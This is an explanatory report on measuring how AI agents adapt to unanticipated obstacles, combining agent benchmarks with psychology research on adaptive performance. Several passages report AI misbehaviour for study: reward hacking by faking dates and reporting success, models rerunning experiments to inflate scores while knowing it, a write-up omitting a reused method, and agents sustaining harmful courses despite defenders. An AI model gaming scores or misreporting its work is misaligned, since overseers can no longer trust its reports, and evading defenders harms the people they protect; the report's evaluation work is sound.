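# Measuring how well AI agents adapt to unanticipated obstacles

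## What counts as adapting to an unanticipated obstacle, and why might it bear on risk?

In tests of AI agents, adaptability is the ability to notice an obstacle that nobody anticipated, revise the plan and still reach the goal, or to stop correctly when the goal is out of reach. Companies want agents that keep working when a tool breaks or a website changes. The same ability concerns people who study the dangers of AI, because it might also let an agent continue a harmful course of action when events or defenders get in its way. Existing tests range from grid puzzles to software with planted faults. It is not yet known whether any of them predicts dangerous behaviour.

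### Agents, scaffolds and tests

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, observing the result of each action. For example, a company might want to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new online service. An employee gives an agent the logins and a short instruction to copy every record, leave the originals alone, and report when the two sets of records match. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing tool calls, which are requests in a set format, such as "read records 1 to 100", that ordinary software carries out.

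That software is the scaffold (developers also call it a harness). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, describes the usual loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal and the types of action available. The model writes its reasoning and names its next action. The scaffold runs that action and adds the action and its result to the prompt, and the model chooses again. A scaffold can also supply memory, hand subtasks to further copies of the model, or automatically resend a failed request, in which case the model may get no sign of the failure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and scaffold together.

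A benchmark is a standardised test, usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, that lets people compare systems. Many benchmarks involve no agent. In a static abstraction test, the solver infers a rule from examples and cannot act to learn more. The best-known are ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). Each task typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, with no grid larger than 30 cells by 30. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid, with two attempts at each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the rule is to crop the picture to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured shapes and put each into the hole that matches it. The tasks require no specialist knowledge, and each task in the scored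 sets was solved by at least two members of the public.

A puzzle like this and a records job that has gone wrong both require working out a rule from little evidence. But the puzzle solver knows from the start that there is a rule to find, has all the evidence on the page, and can guess wrong without damaging anything.

### Unanticipated by whom?

Halfway through the move, at record 20,001, the new service switches from reading dates with the day first to reading them with the month first. It returns an error for a record dated 25/12/2024, because there is no 25th month. It accepts a record dated 03/04/2025 without an error and files 3 April as 4 March.

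An unanticipated obstacle is an event that blocks the agent's current plan and that neither its instructions nor its plan provided for. An event blocks a plan if the agent would miss its goal by following the plan unchanged. By this definition, the misfiled April date blocks the plan just as the rejected December date does.

Many changes to an agent's environment don't hinder it. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) tested a program on CartPole, a toy control problem in which the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed the simulated physics without retuning the program. Over a wide range, new values for gravity or for the strength of a push made no difference to its performance, even though its internal predictions were now wrong. A steady sideways force did hurt its performance. The paper separates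 such cases by regret, which is the loss from the action the program takes minus the loss from the best action available in the changed world, so a change with zero regret is new but is not an obstacle.

"Unanticipated" is harder to define, because an event can be expected in one sense and unexpected in another. Four things matter for testing: what the task designer knew, what the user expected, what the agent's current plan allowed for and what the model's training data covered. If a tester staged the records job, the tester wrote the date change into the script and knew which record it would affect. The employee did not expect the change, and the agent's plan (read, send, count) did not allow for it. However, the model's training data almost certainly contains thousands of complaints about day-first and month-first dates.

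Researchers define novelty in different ways. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, defined novel situations as ones that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about an agent's model of the external world", a definition that *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) calls good but very broad. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) likewise treats novelty as relative to what a given agent knows, and distinguishes it from surprise, which is the occurrence of something improbable in its context. The date change is a surprise in this sense but not much of a novelty. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, distinguished handling situations that are new to the system from handling situations that are new to both the system and its developer. The distinction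 matters because a developer who foresees an obstacle can build in the remedy, and the system's success then reflects the developer's foresight.

An obstacle can also be new to its designer but familiar to the model. Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles is meant to be unique, and the official scoring uses private ones. Yet *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on an interactive successor, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number-to-colour code in its reasoning when the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. The foundation suspects that developers' models have trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of similar puzzles. A single reasoning trace shows only that the model had seen the format, not that it had practised the rules. Still, it illustrates why testers find it hardest to establish whether an obstacle is new relative to the training data.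 They can write the obstacle themselves, keep it out of the instructions and often read the agent's plan in the log, but they can rarely inspect what the model learned from.

### The stages of adaptation, and what can pass for it

Research on planning programs split adaptation into parts well before today's agents existed. *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018) describes goal-driven autonomy, a design in which a program predicts the state of the world after each action, detects any mismatch, explains it and forms a new goal. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) gives ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) as an example. Adding execution and stopping to detection, explanation and goal formation makes five stages, and the records job requires all of them.

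1. Noticing. The December error is hard to miss. To catch the April record, the agent has to read back something it has already sent and compare it with the original. ("Noticing" means only that the mismatch changes what the agent does next.)
2. Diagnosing. An error could come from a corrupt record, an expired login, a brief outage or a new format. The agent can find out by experiment, for example by sending one test date in both orders.
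3. Replanning. The agent must convert the remaining dates and also repair those it sent after the change. The first 20,000 records are already correct, and "fixing" them would spoil them.
4. Carrying out the new plan, across thousands of records, without losing its place.
5. Knowing when to stop. Suppose the new format also demands a tax number that the old database never held. No honest plan finishes the job now, and the right course is to leave everything intact and tell the employee.

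A static puzzle mainly tests the second of these stages, and it leaves out the experiments. A pass-or-fail score on the whole job covers all five stages, but failing at any of them produces the same zero, so a tester cannot tell from the score alone which ability was missing.

A pass can mislead as well. An agent that happened to choose a bulk upload, one that bypasses the date field's new rule, would finish the job without ever meeting the obstacle. Such a run carries no information about recovery. For this reason Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, report two numbers for their benchmark ToolMaze, which breaks tools on purpose. One is plain task success. The other is a recovery rate, calculated only over the runs that hit the fault:

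recovery rate = runs that hit the obstacle and overcame it ÷ runs that hit the obstacle

Say that 100 agents attempt the records job, 40 of them avoid the date change by luck, and 24 of the other 60 work around it. If the lucky 40 all finish, task success is 64% and the recovery rate is 40%. (ToolMaze also credits an agent for rightly giving up on an unsolvable task, so its figure is a little wider than the formula.)

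Retrying is harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues sort faults by whether they produce an explicit error or a plausible wrong answer, and by whether they are temporary or permanent. Sending the record again is the right response to a temporary outage, but it will keep failing after the date change because that fault is permanent. Retrying is blind when the agent continues after the results have shown that it does not work.

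The agent could also cheat by replacing every rejected date with 01/01/2000, which is valid in either order. The counts on the two sides would match and the agent would report success, but thousands of customers would have the wrong date on file. This is reward hacking, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as finding unintended shortcuts that score well without fulfilling the intended goal. A grader can catch it by inspecting the records instead of the agent's closing message. Other cases are harder to grade. In a flight-booking test described by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but the result was better for the customer. Whether that is a clever workaround or a breach depends on what the customer and the airline would each have accepted, which a success rate can't show. Evaluators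 interested in risk should report such runs separately rather than discard them, because a readiness to get past obstacles by breaking rules is itself worth knowing about.

### From adaptability to danger

The argument that adaptability bears on risk runs roughly as follows.

1. Dangerous autonomy is the capacity to pursue a harmful course over time without human help and despite setbacks.
2. Any long course of action meets obstacles that its plan did not provide for. A harmful one will meet more of them once people find out, because they will close accounts, revoke passwords and shut down servers.
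3. Without human help, the agent has to get past these obstacles itself.
4. So an agent with little adaptability cannot sustain a harmful course for long, and a measure of adaptability is evidence about dangerous autonomy.

The first premise has wide support. Kinniment and colleagues list four things an AI system must do on its own to count as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", including recognising that a strategy has failed and adopting another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes achieving goals "in spite of obstacles" among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's safety framework, in which OpenAI warned of "scaled misuse that can adapt to environmental changes". But this agreement is weak evidence for the premise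 if adaptation is part of the definition of dangerous autonomy, because the premise is then true by definition.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, about how often obstacles arise and how hard they are to overcome. There is some old evidence that obstacles matter. When Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on 12 tasks in 2023, the agents often produced plausible plans and completed many individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome the difficulties that arose in complex tasks. Those agents are several generations out of date, so the finding is little evidence of where current agents fail.

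Even if every premise holds, adaptability is only one contributor to risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also pairs capabilities with propensities. An agent that handles the date change perfectly has shown that it can do its job well, but not how it would use that skill elsewhere.

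The main objection is that much harm requires only routine steps. Kinniment and colleagues themselves point out that "low-tech" threats such as ransomware and blackmail could do significant damage if large populations of AI copies carried them out. Suppose that only one in fifty attempts at some fraud meets no obstacles, and that the agent gives up whenever it meets one. Ten thousand copies making one attempt each would still complete about 200 frauds. A single agent with broad permissions can also do lasting damage in a few steps, before it meets an obstacle.

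This objection refutes the claim that all serious harm requires adaptability, but it is weaker against the claim about sustained harm. Copies that follow the same routine depend on the same weak point, so a defender who closes it stops them all at once. To resume the campaign, the agents would have to adapt by finding another way in.

What testers should measure depends on which position is right. If the argument is right, they should put obstacles in the agent's path, preferably of the kind that defenders create, and report how often it recovers. A low recovery rate would be somewhat reassuring, but only about the agent tested. Kinniment and colleagues warn of their own results that better scaffolding or further training could produce a more dangerous agent from the same model. If the objection is right, a low recovery rate would not be reassuring, and testers should measure how often agents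 complete harmful routines, what each attempt costs and how many copies could run. Testers can collect much of this data from the same runs if they record which runs met an obstacle.

### Three kinds of validity

Whichever score a tester reports, it needs evidence of construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered any such evidence. A "recovery" score that rises when agents avoid the date change by luck would have a problem with construct validity.

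Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later criterion, the real outcome that people care about. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats performance in deployment as the criterion. For dangerous autonomy, the criterion would have to be something that agents do outside the test, and such outcomes are much harder to find.

Incremental validity is the predictive power that a measure adds to existing or easier-to-run measures. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adapts the idea to AI leaderboards by asking whether several underlying factors predict a benchmark's scores better than one general index. For adaptability, the existing measures are puzzle scores and plain task success. A recovery test is worth the extra effort if adding it to those two measures helps an evaluator forecast more accurately which agents will get past the next changed format.

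## How is adaptability measured in people?

Employers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed, because they want to hire people who will cope when the job changes. Industrial and organisational psychologists, who study people at work, call this adaptive performance. Howe (2014), in *Fool Me Once, Shame on You; Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, describes it as the ability to respond effectively to changes in the nature of one's work. Psychologists mostly measure it by asking supervisors to rate their staff, or by changing the rules of a task without warning and recording how people's scores change. The two methods give partly different results about who adapts well, and the rule-change experiments are much easier to apply to agents than the ratings are.

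### Eight kinds of adaptive behaviour

Pulakos, Arad and colleagues (2000), in *Adaptability in the workplace*, started from what workers had done. They analysed more than 1,000 critical incidents from 21 jobs. A critical incident is a short account of a situation at work, what the person did about it and how it turned out. Earlier research had suggested six dimensions of adaptability, and the incidents added two more (handling emergencies and handling stress), as Pulakos, Dorsey and White (2006) explain in a chapter also called *Adaptability in the Workplace*. The full list is:

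- Handling emergencies: reacting quickly and sensibly to danger, and making decisions under time pressure.
- Handling work stress: staying calm under a heavy workload or after bad news.
- Solving problems creatively: finding new approaches when the usual ones fail or resources run short.
- Dealing with uncertain and unpredictable situations: changing plans and priorities readily, and acting without the full picture.
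- Learning new tasks, technologies and procedures.
- Interpersonal adaptability: adjusting to different people and taking their views and criticism seriously.
- Cultural adaptability: learning the customs of another country or organisation and working within them.
- Physical adaptability: working in heat, cold, noise or dirt, or at physically demanding tasks.

The same team then wrote the Job Adaptability Inventory, a questionnaire about how much a job requires each kind of behaviour, and gave it to people in 24 jobs. They analysed the answers using factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. An exploratory analysis of 1,619 respondents supported the eight dimensions. The team then ran a confirmatory analysis, which tests a structure fixed in advance, on the other 1,715 respondents, whom they had set aside. The eight-factor model fitted well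 there too, so the grouping is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

However, the inventory describes jobs rather than the people in them. Firefighters need physical adaptability and interpreters need cultural adaptability, so answers about those two demands will vary separately from job to job. But people who are good at one may still be better than average at the other.

### Who gets rated as adaptable?

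Pulakos, Schmitt and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Adaptive Performance*, studied individuals rather than jobs. Supervisors rated how adaptively 739 military personnel performed. The personnel completed conventional tests of cognitive ability and personality, plus three new measures based on the eight dimensions. The new measures covered past experience of situations that required adapting, interest in such situations, and self-efficacy, or confidence in handling them.

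The results again supported the eight-dimension model. Cognitive ability, personality and the three new questionnaires all predicted the supervisors' ratings. Incremental validity is a harder test, because a new measure must improve the prediction beyond what ability and personality already give. Only some of the questions about past experience did so. The gain was modest, but it makes sense that people who have adapted before tend to get good ratings for adapting now.

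The study was also concurrent, meaning that the researchers compared the predictors with current rather than later performance. It shows what correlates with a reputation for adaptability, but it is weaker evidence that an employer could identify adaptable recruits years ahead.

*Personality and Adaptive Performance at Work* (Huang, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) pooled 71 independent samples totalling 7,535 people. Emotional stability and ambition were both related to adaptive performance. *Keeping Calm and Carrying On* (Richels, Day and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the study and reports that openness to experience (curiosity and a liking for new ideas) made no contribution, and that the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.20 after correction for unreliable measurement. Even a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the differences between people (0.20 squared), so an employer who hired on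 personality alone would learn very little about who will adapt.

Personality does not predict ordinary performance much better than it predicts adaptability. *Big five personality traits and performance*, a synthesis of more than 50 meta-analyses, reports correlations with job performance of 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.14 for extraversion and −0.15 for neuroticism. So weak effects are normal in this field and don't show that adaptability is unusually hard to predict.

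### Changing the rules without warning

The task-change experiment does not need a supervisor to measure adaptability. People learn a task, the experimenter changes its rules without telling them, and their scores show how well they cope.

*Adaptability to changing task contexts* (LePine, Colquitt and Erez, 2000) describes an experiment in which 73 undergraduates made decisions on 75 problems during a three-hour computer simulation. The rules for the correct decision changed after problem 25 and again after problem 50. Of the three traits measured, only cognitive ability predicted performance before the first change. After the changes its effect grew, and the two personality traits also predicted performance. Students high in openness made better decisions, as the researchers expected, but those high in conscientiousness unexpectedly made worse ones.

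Further analysis traced the conscientiousness result to dependability, the part of the trait that covers order, dutifulness and deliberation, and not to competence, achievement striving or self-discipline. Dutiful students may have kept applying rules they had worked to learn, although the trait scores don't measure what students were thinking.

With only 73 students, this surprising result could easily be a fluke, but LePine (2003), in *Team adaptation and postchange performance*, found much the same pattern in 73 teams. After an unforeseen change, teams did better if their members had higher cognitive ability, achievement and openness, and lower dependability. They did better because they reorganised their members' roles more effectively. The repeated result makes chance a less likely explanation. It also suggests that choosing people, or agents, on their record in stable conditions may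 favour traits such as neatness and rule-following, which may stop helping when the rules change.

### Separating the drop from the relearning

An average score after the change combines how far performance fell with how quickly it recovered. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change*, separated the two with a discontinuous growth model, which fits a trend to the scores before the change and lets both the level and the slope shift at the change. They call the immediate loss "transition adaptation" and the later relearning "reacquisition adaptation". The model also estimates each person's initial performance and how fast they learned the original task.

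Suppose that Ana and Ben each complete ten blocks of problems, and the rules change after block 5. In a simple version of the model with straight lines, the scores are:

before the change: score = starting score + learning rate × blocks since the start

after the change: score = projected score − drop + relearning rate × blocks since the change

The projected score is the score a person would have had at block 6 if the old trend had continued. Ana and Ben have the same scores until the change, so both have a projected score of 90.

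| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in blocks 1 to 5 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| Projected score in block 6 | 90 | 90 |
| Scores in blocks 6 to 10 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 56, 58, 60, 62, 64 |
| Drop | 50 | 34 |
| Relearning rate per block | 10 | 2 |
| Average after the change | 60 | 60 |

Their averages are identical, but Ana lost more and recovered five times as fast. The length of a test can therefore affect who looks more adaptable. Ben would have looked more adaptable if this test had stopped after block 7, but Ana would have looked better by a wide margin if it had run to block 12.

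Because real scores are noisy, researchers fit the model to many people at once, letting each person have their own drop and relearning rate. They can then test whether a trait predicts either one. The straight line is a strong assumption, because people usually improve more slowly as they approach their best. If Ana would have levelled off at 84 without the change, her loss was 44 points rather than 50. Howe fitted both a linear and a curved version of the model.

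Lang and Bliese's main finding was that people with higher general mental ability suffered larger drops in performance when the task changed. People who have learned the old rules best can lose the most when those rules stop working. Lang and Bliese found no evidence that ability was related to the speed of relearning. LePine, Colquitt and Erez found that ability mattered more to performance after the change. The two findings are compatible because one concerns the size of the drop and the other concerns the level of performance after it. For example, someone whose score falls from 90 to 60 loses more than someone whose score falls from 60 to 50, but still scores higher.

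Which of these quantities to use depends on what the score is for. An employer who wants to know how much a reorganisation will disrupt work needs to measure the drop in performance. Someone worried about what a capable opponent could still do after a setback needs to measure the level of performance afterwards and how fast it is rising.

The link with ability may also depend on the kind of goal people are given. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance* argues that some goals may lead able people to choke, or perform worse than expected, and that the link may change as people gain experience of unexpected changes. Howe tested both factors with 261 students on a stock-pricing exercise, giving them different goals and more than one change. Howe also used event history analysis, a method for studying how long something takes to happen, to examine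 when participants recognised the first and later changes. This is useful because people can recover slowly either because they relearn slowly or because they haven't noticed the change.

### Is it different from being good at the job?

Some psychologists treat adaptive performance as a separate part of job performance. Howe argues that it is conceptually distinct from task performance (doing the core duties) and contextual performance (helping colleagues and the organisation), and probably has different causes. *Criterion validity of the 10 personality aspects for performance in South Africa* uses a questionnaire with five dimensions of performance (in-role, extra-role, adaptive, leadership and counterproductive). Researchers agree less on how many parts adaptive performance itself has. Richels and colleagues favour dividing it into reactive adaptation (handling demands that others impose)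 and proactive adaptation (creating new demands oneself), though they note that researchers often treat it as a single general factor.

Supervisors' ratings are poor evidence for whether adaptive performance is distinct from good performance in general. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, reports the common complaint that such ratings are too subjective. A supervisor who thinks well of an employee may give high marks on every dimension, which would make the two kinds of performance look the same. The same bias could distort findings about what predicts adaptability. Calm, ambitious people may be rated as more adaptable because they adapt better, or only because they impress their supervisors. Self-reports have a similar problem, since a confident person may overstate both their self-efficacy and their past successes.

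Objective records such as production and sales figures also have limits. Gottfredson notes that they capture only part of a job and reflect working conditions outside the worker's control. Psychologists have no ultimate standard for checking their measures of job performance. Stokes, Schneider and Lyons (2010), in *Adaptive performance*, called this a criterion problem and set out to test whether subjective ratings and objective task scores agree. A trait can predict one but not the other. Openness may be an example, since it helped in both of LePine's experiments but contributed nothing in Huang and colleagues' review of performance at work.

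The best evidence that adaptability is a separate ability comes from the task-change experiments, where the traits that predicted performance changed when the rules did. But the later rules may simply have been harder, or may have suited open-minded people for reasons unrelated to the change. A control group that learned those rules from the start could test these explanations. If openness helped that group just as much, it would be helping with the task itself rather than with adapting. It would also be useful to know whether people who recover well from one change recover well from a very different one. If they don't, adaptability may be a set of skills for handling particular kinds of change rather than one general ability.

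### What carries over to agents

The task-change experiment carries over best to AI agents, and researchers who test AI systems on changed rules already use similar measures. In some ways it works better on agents than on people. Ana can take the test unprepared only once, because after one surprise she will expect another. A tester can start the same agent from the same point a hundred times, change the rules in half of the runs and compare the results. This comparison measures the drop in performance directly, without projecting a trend line. Other copies of the agent can start with the new rules and serve as the control group.

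Relearning is harder to measure in agents. People remember the previous block, but many agents start each run with no memory of the last one, so a relearning curve exists only within a single long run unless the scaffold saves notes between runs. Moving 40,000 customer records is a long enough job. After the date format changes at record 20,001, a tester could plot the share of correctly filed dates in each batch of 100 records, and separately note when the agent first checks a date it has already sent. Neither measure would show whether the agent repaired its earlier mistakes. A test in which every problem has a correct answer, as in LePine, Colquitt and Erez's simulation, also can't show whether a person or agent knows when to stop.

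Ratings of agents have the same faults as ratings of people, whether the rater is a person or another model, and an agent's description of its own adaptability can't replace observing it at work. Gottfredson's point about working conditions also applies, since an agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, just as a salesperson's figures depend partly on the territory. The critical-incident method is more promising because agents leave detailed logs. Researchers could collect a thousand cases in which an agent met an obstacle and sort them by what the agent did, instead of deciding in advance what adaptability consists of.

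Of the eight dimensions, creative problem solving, dealing with uncertainty, and learning new tools and procedures apply to agents almost unchanged. One part of handling emergencies, deciding quickly on poor information, also applies. Cultural and interpersonal adaptability matter when the job involves people. Physical adaptability has no counterpart in an agent that works only through software, and handling work stress doesn't carry over in its human form. When Richels and colleagues changed the demands of a video game that 214 students were playing, extra effort helped afterwards only for players whose emotions fluctuated less, and there is no good reason to build a test of agents around that mechanism.

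A tester interested in dangerous autonomy could use the inventory's approach to ask which kinds of adaptability a harmful course of action would require. For example, getting back into a system after a defender has revoked a password might require creative problem solving, or it might require interpersonal adaptability if the easiest way in is to persuade someone at the help desk to reset the password.

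## How do agents perform when the rules change?

Agents usually do worse when the rules change, and their performance under the old rules does not reliably predict how much worse. Researchers began testing this on game-playing programs around 2020, and several groups tested language-model agents in 2026. The hard part is making sure the change is new to the agent, because an agent that saw it in training may be remembering the answer instead of adapting.

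### Keeping the test out of the training data

A held-out environment is a test environment kept out of training and development. If the test leaks, developers can build its solutions into their agents and a model can memorise them, which researchers call contamination.

The simplest safeguard is a private test set, such as the one used for the official scores on ARC-AGI-3. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* applies the idea to research by giving an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and having that paper's authors grade the result. But to test a model that runs on its developer's servers, a tester has to send the tasks there, and the developer could keep them and train its next model on them.

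Testers can also use material that appeared after the developer collected the model's training data. This takes little effort, but it may stop working when the next model comes out. Another option is to secretly change a familiar task, often partway through. Even a game as well known as Monopoly can be used this way, as long as the change is unfamiliar.

### A training method the models had not seen

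*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI used dates to keep the solution out of the agents' training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent's score was its method's gain as a percentage of SDPO's gain. For example, if SDPO raised a result from 50 to 70, a method that raised it from 50 to 53 would score 15%.

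Sol scored 15%, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training, and its gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. An evaluator who trusted the write-ups would have recorded two successful recoveries from failed experiments.

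GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never named the method in its own write-up. Its score is little evidence of whether it could have invented the method. Neither newer model matched the original result, which suggests that carrying out a known idea is also hard.

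With one invention and two clean runs, this is a small test, and it measures inventiveness more than recovery from an obstacle.

### SAIL-ON's secret changes

Planted changes have a longer history. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023), DARPA's SAIL-ON program, announced in 2019, split its researchers into two groups. One group built novelty generators, and the other built agents that had to detect, characterise and cope with the novelty.

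A working group sorted the novelties into eight levels. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a simulated mission in which an AI-controlled jet must destroy an ammunition depot while evading missile launchers.

| Level | What changes | Example from the jet mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals of their own | A civilian town appears nearby, and the jet must not fire on it |
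| 2. Agents | Things with goals of their own | The launchers' missiles fly further |
| 3. Actions | What other agents can do | The launchers become mobile |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A sensor breaks and sends the jet no data |
| 5. Interactions | How things affect one another | A sensor sends the jet false data |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everyone | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
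| 7. Goals | What other agents are trying to do | The launchers stop guarding the depot and hunt the jet |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent's action directly causes | An enemy fighter appears in mid-mission |

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) calls the sixth level "environments". A higher level is not necessarily harder. The date change in the records job fits best under rules, because it applies to every record. The hierarchy is most useful as a checklist, since an agent that copes with new objects might still fail when somebody starts working against it, a level 7 change.

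Chadwick and colleagues also give half marks to an agent that aborts the mission without losses. This gives the agent credit for knowing when to stop, which a win rate doesn't measure.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent built for the program's Monopoly test. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple programs. At some point the evaluators changed one thing, such as the rent on a hotel or the order of the properties, and kept the change for the remaining games. They never told the agent's builders what the changes were, but the builders could guess what kinds to expect. The agent already tracked rents and dice and updated its estimates when they shifted, so some of its success reflects the builders' foresight.

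The evaluators used two main measures:

detection accuracy = trials in which the agent detected the change, with no false alarm before it ÷ all trials

novelty reaction performance = the agent's win rate after the change ÷ a baseline agent's win rate before the change

How often Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent detected changes to the game was a poor guide to how often it won. Before any change, it won 76% of its games. When the evaluators made hard changes to the board's layout and colour sets, it detected only 32% of them but won 82% of its games. When they added hard new classes of objects or actions, it detected 48% of them but won only 29% of its games. Some of the layout changes probably either didn't hinder this agent or hindered its opponents more.

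### What the reaction score hides

Suppose that the baseline agent wins 60% of its games before the change, and that three other agents take the test.

| | Wins before | Wins after | Novelty reaction performance | Share of its own win rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | 67% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Agent C | 30% | 30% | 0.5 | 100% |

Agent A lost a third of its wins when the rules changed, yet it gets the same score as Agent B, which lost none. Agent C also lost none, but its score is half that of A and B. The score therefore mixes skill at ordinary Monopoly with the ability to adapt.

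Scoring agents against a fixed standard prevents a team from improving its score by having its agent play badly before the change, which it could do if evaluators compared each agent only with its own record. Novelty reaction performance also reflects how well an agent plays after the change, which matters most when evaluators are worried about a dangerous agent. However, reporting this measure alone causes problems.

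A better report would separate performance before the change, the immediate drop, the speed of recovery and final performance, much as Lang and Bliese did for people. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) come close to this in *NovGrid*. They trained a program to fetch a key and open a door on a small grid, then changed which key opened the door. The program's score had been high but fell to 0.05. It rose to 0.22 after one more attempt and settled at about 0.8 after some 300,000 further steps. *NovelGym* (2024) also compares how long the agent takes to solve the task before the change and after adapting.

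Balloch and colleagues also address a possibility that the experiments on people left open, that the new rules might simply have been harder than the old ones. They distinguish changes that lengthen the best solution, shorten it or leave its length the same. Swapping the keys leaves the length the same, so a longer task can't explain the drop.

Testing an agent on one change, even with many measurements, is not enough to establish a general ability to adapt. Gamage and colleagues therefore applied each of eight novelties to each of five physical situations in a game based on Angry Birds, for 40 combinations. Human players adapted better and faster than the programs of 2023.

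### Changed rules for language-model agents

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) modifies terminal tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. The software examines how GPT-5.5 solved a task, picks a condition the solution relied on (for example, that the agent could write to a certain folder) and makes it false. The instruction and the grading stay the same. The software keeps the changed task only if the original solution fails and an adapted one works. Every task therefore contains a real obstacle that an agent can overcome, so none tests whether an agent knows when to give up.

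Seven models attempted the original and changed versions of three sets of tasks. Average success fell from 84% to 53% on the first set, from 64% to 38% on the second and from 56% to 40% on the third. The ranking of the models also changed. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks (94.5% to 89.4%) but lost on the changed ones (61.9% to 74.2%). This is some of the best evidence that a test of adaptation can give an evaluator information that plain task success does not.

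Singh and colleagues then told the agents in advance what had changed, but not what to do about it. This recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so most of the loss came from having to work out the change during the task. The main difficulty came after noticing the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its plan in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The weaker models more often retried what had already failed. These figures may overstate GPT-5.5's performance, because it also judged the logs and the software discarded any changed task that it could not solve.

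In these tasks the change is in place from the start, so it contradicts what the model learned in training rather than anything it learned during the task. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the rules midway, as LePine and colleagues did with students. An agent chooses one of four responses to each case in a series, and can test invented cases to learn the hidden rule. Then, without warning, a different factor replaces one of those that matter, and the effect of a second factor reverses.

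Random choices score 0 on this test and perfect ones score 100. Two of the eight models learned too little before the rule changed for their scores to fall much. The other six lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after the change, and finished between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level. In 36% of the runs that Wang and colleagues could compare, the model described the rule the same way before and after the change. Making the agents try more cases did not help, which suggests that they were choosing uninformative ones. However, the testers removed finished cases from the agents' context, so these agents had less information than many working agents would have. The eight models also did not include the strongest ones available.

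Stronger models did much better on a related test. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure how a material conducts and stores heat, using a simulator that in some tasks lacked part of the real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample. The agents had to give ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true values. In the tasks with missing physics, the ranges contained the true values 94% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 20% to 62% for seven other models.

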